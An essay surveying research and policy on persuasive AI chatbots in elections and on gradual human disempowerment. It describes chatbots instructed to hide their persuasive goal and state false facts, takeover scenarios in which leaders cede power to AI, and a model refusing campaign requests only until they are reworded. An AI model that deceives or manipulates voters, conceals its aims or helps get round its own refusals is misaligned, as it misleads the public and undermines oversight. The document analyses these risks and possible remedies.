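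*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) doesn't count delegation by itself as permanent disempowerment, because people may keep real decision rights, the option of a replacement and institutions that can revise the arrangement. By this test, a council that delegates its benefits office to an AI still controls the office if it has independent auditors and a second supplier, even if it never overrules the AI. If the council relies on the supplier's own reports and no longer employs anyone who can assess a claim, it has kept little more than the legal right to cancel the contract. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how institutions could reach this point by treating human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and cutting it back until people lack the expertise and standing to challenge the AI's decisions.

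### Whether the loss would be global and permanent

Kulveit and colleagues warn of a loss that is both global and permanent, which is a much stronger claim than saying that a benefits office, or even a country, will be badly run. Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent only if humanity loses its influence over the long-term course of civilisation and has no realistic way of getting it back. Showing that disempowerment is permanent therefore takes separate evidence that humanity couldn't realistically regain its influence, as well as evidence that it has lost it.

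Jedlička thinks gradual scenarios leave out people's resistance, which is the main reason to expect a recovery. In his reading, Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the losses worse but none that slows them. Disruptive technology has provoked organised resistance before, from the Luddites who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 to the Hollywood writers who demanded limits on AI in 2023. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the Luddites were. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a uniform worldwide loss less likely.

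People don't need accurate beliefs to resist. Jedlička notes that when companies cut jobs, whom the public blames matters more than whether AI was the cause. This complicates the link between reasoning and control, because a confused public may be angry and rebellious rather than passive. It could overthrow a government and still leave the faulty system in place, or destroy a system that was working well.

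Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may not be able to rely on revolt. Rulers have always needed soldiers and police, who might change sides, but automated forces would not. AI surveillance could also help a government stop protests before they grew. Countries that limited AI to protect their citizens' influence might fall behind economically, leaving the most powerful economies in places where people had the least say. This is plausible, but it depends on the size of the economic penalty, which nobody knows.

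The critique's final argument for optimism is that a gradual problem gives people time to respond. They will understand it better once it has begun, and will have AI to help them. Leaders who deal with each other repeatedly can also reward cooperation and punish cheating. One of the paper's authors replied that leaders may knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a century of wealth and power followed by their AI taking over. Leaders who refuse may lose out to those who accept. Even leaders who want to cooperate may not agree on how to divide the gains.

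Qureshi, summarising a podcast interview about concentrated power, reports the objection that many people would oppose it because almost everyone would lose from it, including some of today's elites and the staff of AI companies that had fallen behind. The interview's guest feared that economic losses would make these people less able to resist, and that confusion would stop them from noticing the danger in time.

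On this evidence, persuasive AI could plausibly keep a country from correcting serious mistakes for years. A permanent loss of control depends much more on whether AI has also replaced the people who could take it back. The city could reopen its old benefits office within a year or two if it could still hire people who knew how to assess claims. A country that had automated its courts, tax office and army would have far more to rebuild, and might have to rely on the same AI systems for instructions.

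## What could stop or slow the process

In the tram example, a campaign gives up accuracy when the gain exceeds the chance of getting caught times the penalty (g > pL). Remedies can reduce the gain, make detection more likely, raise the penalty or help voters judge what they hear. Rivalry makes this harder, because a remedy that only the more careful campaign adopts may help its rival win.

### Slower chatbots and truthful ones

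When chatbots in a British experiment had to write as slowly and briefly as people do, they lost their entire lead over coached debaters. A legal limit on speed and length would be fairly easy to enforce, since any voter who received a 300-word reply within a second could show it to a regulator. But it would have to bind both sides, because the limit in the experiment reduced the AI's persuasive effect by about four points per conversation, and no campaign in a tied race would give that up voluntarily. The limit would also cut true claims along with false ones.

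Training for truthfulness is more selective. When researchers told a chatbot to use only accurate arguments, it lost about two-thirds of its power to promote conspiracy theories but no detectable power to argue against them. A company that trained its model this way would mainly make it less useful to customers whose case depended on falsehoods. Every campaign that rented the model would face the same restriction.

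But those customers could go elsewhere, because most of the newer models in the same study still promoted conspiracy theories when told to. Campaigns with a reasonable case have less reason to switch if accurate models persuade well, as GPT-5.6 Terra did. Forethought proposes public tests that compare how honest AI systems are, to give companies a reason to compete on honesty. A test that only checked individual claims would miss a chatbot that misled people by leaving facts out.

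### Labels and fuller disclosure

Lawmakers have mostly responded by requiring labels. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system.

Knowing that AI wrote a message seems to make little difference to whether it persuades people. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave people policy messages that were labelled as written by AI, labelled as written by a human, or unlabelled. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Almost 95 per cent of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on their opinions, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they meant to share it.

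Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested labels in their experiment with GPT-5.6 Terra, in which the chatbot spoke for a campaign. One group of participants saw no label, and a second saw an EU-style label before and during the chat. A third saw the same label and a card quoting the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would argue for and the order to hide its persuasive goal.

| What participants saw | Attitude shift |
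|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The label probably failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98 per cent of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI, and almost 30 per cent of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

Some older studies did find that people viewed messages less favorably when they were labeled as AI-written. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one in which people judged arguments with this label less persuasive, and another in which people disliked vaccine messages that carried it. But these studies recorded what people thought of the messages, and people may still be swayed by an argument they rate lower because it came from AI. The newer studies measured whether opinions changed.

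A label might matter more before a conversation starts. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required participants to exchange at least two rounds of messages, so they couldn't measure whether a label would stop people from replying. In the midterms, only about one campaign text in a hundred led to a conversation, so a label that put off even a few of the people who would otherwise reply would noticeably shrink a chatbot's reach.

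Showing participants the instructions made them argue back more and find the conversation more manipulative. It also made them judge the campaign's methods less acceptable and support stronger penalties against it, so disclosure might increase L as well as reduce g. In the tram example, halving the gain would halve the chance of detection needed to keep a campaign accurate, from 15 to 7.5 per cent.

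Campaigns are unlikely to halve their chatbots' effect by choice, so a law would have to require this remedy. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest building on the EU's rules for political advertising, which require advertisers to name the sponsor and explain how they targeted people, but don't cover chatbots. They also note that a campaign could misreport its instructions, so someone must be able to audit them. The warning may also become less effective if people see it every day.

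### Catching false claims

Shoppers seem to be as bad at detecting a biased chatbot as voters are at detecting false claims. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes two experiments with 2,012 people, some of whom chose products with the help of a chatbot that promoted sponsored ones. Only 22.3 per cent of the people who used this chatbot noticed any bias. Disclosures like those online shops already use seemed too weak to help.

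A voter's own AI assistant could do the checking instead. Suppose one voter in 200 has an assistant that checks campaign messages, and it catches a particular false claim 80 per cent of the time. Each conversation then has a 0.4 per cent chance of exposing the claim. If the chatbot repeats the claim in n conversations, the chance that at least one assistant catches it is

1 − 0.996ⁿ

This passes 15 per cent after 41 conversations and reaches 98 per cent after 1,000. A few voters with good checkers could therefore protect everybody else if they made their discoveries public, whereas most other remedies need wider adoption.

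A chatbot that invents a different statistic for each voter would be harder to catch. Fact-checkers would find scattered errors, which the campaign could dismiss as glitches. A law could address this by requiring campaigns to keep transcripts. An auditor could then check 1,000 randomly chosen claims and estimate the share of all claims that were false to within about two percentage points, without having to look for any particular lie.

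Checking tools also make mistakes, and one that relies on the same websites as the persuader will miss the errors on those websites. Forethought warns that people may struggle to tell good checking tools from bad ones, and may keep trusting an early, flawed tool after better ones appear.

Community Notes, X's system of user corrections, shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful, so it doesn't rely on one checker. Forethought imagines extending this system to everything people read online. But the system depends on many people seeing the same message, and nobody else sees what a chatbot tells a voter.

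Another problem is that people often can't tell where something came from. To address this, a camera or publisher can attach a digitally signed provenance record to a file, showing who made the file and how it has changed. A similar record of who owned the Kalamazoo Beacon, the site that posed as a local newspaper, might have kept ChatGPT from citing it as one.

These records become useful only when most honest publishers adopt them. Suppose 90 of 100 websites are honest and 10 are fronts, and no front has a valid record. If 10 per cent of the honest sites have records, 81 honest sites and 10 fronts lack one, so a site without a record has an 11 per cent chance of being a front. If 95 per cent of the honest sites have records, that chance rises to 69 per cent. The first publishers to adopt records therefore take on the burden long before readers can learn much from a missing one.

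Persuaders would also adapt. In one of Forethought's sketches, people browse with tools that trace claims to their source and highlight manipulative language, so politicians switch to subtler language. Forethought still expects a large improvement, because provenance is hard to fake and removing crude manipulation is worthwhile, but this forecast is untested.

### Conversations that reduce false beliefs

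Persuasive AI can also correct false beliefs. In 2024 the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that a short conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth for at least two months. Many researchers had assumed that such beliefs met psychological needs and that facts would do little to change them.

In *Just the Facts* (2026), Costello, Pennycook and Rand removed possible causes of the effect one at a time. In the first of two experiments, 1,290 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4. They rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the discussion, and the average first rating was about 82.

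| What the researchers changed | Fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 |
| Told people that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Told the AI to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
| Told the AI to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only removing the evidence made a clear difference. The groups were too small to reliably reveal differences under about six points, so some of the other changes may have small effects.

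The second experiment used GPT-5.2 and had 903 participants. Belief fell by 14.6 points among people who discussed their theory and by 1.4 among those who talked about something else. A single message tailored to the person's reasons lowered belief by 11.8 points, almost as much as the full conversation. Of the people who had leaned towards believing their theory, 23 per cent leaned against it after the conversation, but most still believed it to some extent.

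People don't have to trust AI for this to work. Costello and colleagues combined their data with two earlier experiments and found that the effect was smaller among people who distrusted AI, but still around 11 points. The AI's evidence also works on people who think they are talking to a human expert, according to *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026).

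Even the short replies here ran to nearly 200 words, so a mild limit on length would probably not weaken a persuader much. Telling people about the AI's aim made it only a little less persuasive, whereas Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure halved their chatbot's effect. Their disclosure also included the chatbot's orders to hide its goal, which may be what put people off. Or perhaps people who expect persuasion examine the arguments more closely, and strong evidence holds up better under scrutiny than a one-sided case for a policy. If so, disclosure would give accurate persuaders an advantage. Researchers could test this by attaching the same disclosure to an accurate chatbot and an inaccurate one.

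A single organisation can offer corrective conversations without anyone's permission, but like a campaign, it has trouble finding an audience. Costello and colleagues paid their participants, and committed believers may not seek out an argument. AI assistants already have an audience, but the companies behind them may have little commercial reason to contradict users, since participants in another experiment preferred a chatbot that argued for their conspiracy theory to one that argued against it.

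### Penalties in law

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, changes what they decide, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Companies that violate it can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

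The ban would probably not cover the tram campaigns. A campaign that told its chatbot to lead with facts did not set out to deceive anyone, even if four in thirty of those facts were false. A regulator would also struggle to prove that a wrong belief about fares had done a voter significant harm. The ban is much better suited to deliberate manipulation than to a race to the bottom.

Another part of the Act, which may matter more, classes AI systems meant to influence how people vote as high-risk. This brings duties such as record-keeping and human oversight. Auditors could check those records, but the duties had not taken effect by December 2026.

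Companies that build the most powerful models can follow a voluntary EU code of practice to help them meet their duties under the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), companies that sign the code must always consider four risks, including harmful manipulation. They must also develop scenarios for how each risk could cause harm. The *Code of Practice* notes that following it is not conclusive proof of obeying the law.

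Only a few US states require campaigns to disclose their bots. California's law, which took effect in 2019, forbids passing a bot off as human online to influence someone's vote. As passed, it covers websites and apps but doesn't clearly cover text messages, which is how campaigns used chatbots in 2026. A campaign can comply by disclosing the bot, but the experiments on labels suggest that disclosure alone would barely change how persuasive the bot is.

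### What AI companies forbid

AI companies can close a campaign's account, which can stop the campaign faster than a court can. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* bans customers from producing or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Both tram campaigns would break this rule if they used OpenAI's models to talk to thousands of voters. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) adds that campaigns may use its tools for planning, translation, everyday writing and other work that people direct. It also says that ChatGPT doesn't carry political ads.

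In January 2024, OpenAI enforced an earlier version of the rule by cutting off Delphi, a start-up that had built Dean.Bot for a group supporting the presidential candidate Dean Phillips. The chatbot imitated Phillips. According to *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*, a short news item, the group then planned to try again with an open-source model. One company's ban therefore delayed the group but didn't remove its reason to use a chatbot.

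OpenAI also looks for covert misuse. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to write more engaging messages with fewer signs that they weren't native speakers. A political campaign whose messages look like ordinary advocacy is probably harder to spot than a scam, and OpenAI would find it harder to justify closing a candidate's account than a scammer's. The model may comply with a campaign's request, or refuse only until the campaign rewords it.

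In August 2025 Anthropic relaxed a broad ban on campaign content, but it still forbade deception and the targeting of voters. In April 2026 it reported testing its models with 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones, which included writing campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8 per cent. The results show that the models can distinguish a blatant request for election misinformation from an ordinary one, but not how often they would detect a campaign whose chatbot got facts wrong even though its instructions seemed harmless.

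### Persuasion in the companies' safety frameworks

The leading AI companies also publish frameworks for preventing the most serious harms from their models. OpenAI's first, from 2023, treated persuasion as one of four categories of risk to measure before releasing a model. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework and said it would handle it through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political use and investigations of misuse (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported in its headline that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

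OpenAI later addressed manipulation again in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the EU code and a California law. The table compares how the three companies now treat manipulation.

| Company | Where it covers manipulation | Capability levels |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Main safety framework | One, still exploratory |
| OpenAI | Separate document for regulators | None yet |
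| Anthropic | Separate document for regulators | Tiers |

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the most specific threshold, which a model reaches if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably lead to severe harm. Google recommends only moderate protection against theft for such a model, because the harm would come slowly and society could defend itself. This reasoning relies on defences like checkers and provenance records, most of which are still unproven.

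Google DeepMind (2026) has shown that a company can test a model's ability to steer people. It measured people's attitudes, then randomly assigned them to read non-AI material, talk to a model explicitly instructed to steer them, or talk to a model without such instructions. Afterwards it measured their attitudes again, as well as their behaviour.

OpenAI argues that many of the dangers, such as influence operations, are better handled by watching for misuse after release. This makes some sense, since finding an audience is often the hardest part of an influence operation, and a laboratory test can't measure that. But monitoring for misuse won't detect a model that gets more facts wrong when an ordinary customer asks it to be persuasive. The British researchers measured this effect, and a company could do the same before release.

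The blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* criticises the 2025 decision on different grounds. It argues that OpenAI left persuasion out because the company considered the harm mundane and reversible, and that the threat won't stay that way. OpenAI has since started to rewrite the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), but it did so because an unreleased model got into outside systems during a cybersecurity test, not because of persuasion.

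Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one for AI that automates research. Manipulation appears instead in a compliance framework that Anthropic published in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI both cover manipulation in the documents they wrote for regulators but not in their main voluntary ones. Regulation seems to have kept manipulation among the risks they cover, when voluntary commitments might not have.

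Competition also affects what companies are willing to promise. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses to add safeguards while others carry on, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. It no longer commits to meeting, on its own, the strictest of its recommendations. When Google decides whether a model is safe enough to release, it may consider whether similar models from other companies have weaker safeguards, because its own release would then add little risk. This is reasonable for each company, but if they all reason this way, the least careful one sets the standard.

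None of the three frameworks is designed to catch small harms that build up slowly. OpenAI's examples of severe harm are single incidents that kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. If thousands of campaigns each left voters slightly worse informed, there might never be an incident to report.

### The case against intervening

Punishing false claims requires someone to decide which claims are false. Ohio once had a commission that ruled on false statements in campaigns. In 2010 a congressman, Steve Driehaus, complained to it about a billboard planned by an anti-abortion group and threatened the billboard's owner with legal action, and the billboard never went up. A federal appeals court struck down Ohio's law in 2016 for violating free speech, and in 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-generated election content. American courts have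 been more willing to accept rules requiring campaigns to disclose who is paying, so a duty to reveal a chatbot's purpose may have a better chance than a ban on false claims.

Leaving the decision to AI companies avoids government censorship but creates a similar problem. A company that trains its model to be truthful has to choose what counts as true, and any mistake it makes reaches every user at once. Many campaign claims are also forecasts that nobody can check yet, such as how the tram will affect house prices. Some conspiracy theories are true, and an AI instructed to argue against all of them would mislead people about those.

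Restrictions could also hurt the campaigns with the least money. Ace Parsi, the West Virginia Democrat whose campaign texted voters with chatbots, was challenging a sitting congressman in a strongly Republican state. CBS News reports that such chatbots can hold thousands of conversations in a day, far more than a small campaign's staff and volunteers could manage. If the law banned them, Parsi could not hire more canvassers to make up for the loss, as a rich opponent could. A small charity, or a health department trying to explain a new vaccine, would have the same problem. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that full disclosure would make a public body's chatbot less persuasive too, and could turn people against that body.

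Another objection is that nobody has yet measured the damage. Laws written in 2026 would be based mostly on laboratory results, and might restrict speech to prevent a harm that turns out to be small. This is a strong argument against banning campaign chatbots, but a weaker one against making campaigns keep transcripts, because those would show how much false information voters were hearing. However, the transcripts would also contain what thousands of people said in private about their politics, so a government that collected them would have a list of its opponents. Auditors could reduce that risk by taking small samples with the names and phone numbers removed, and by making campaigns delete the rest soon after the vote.
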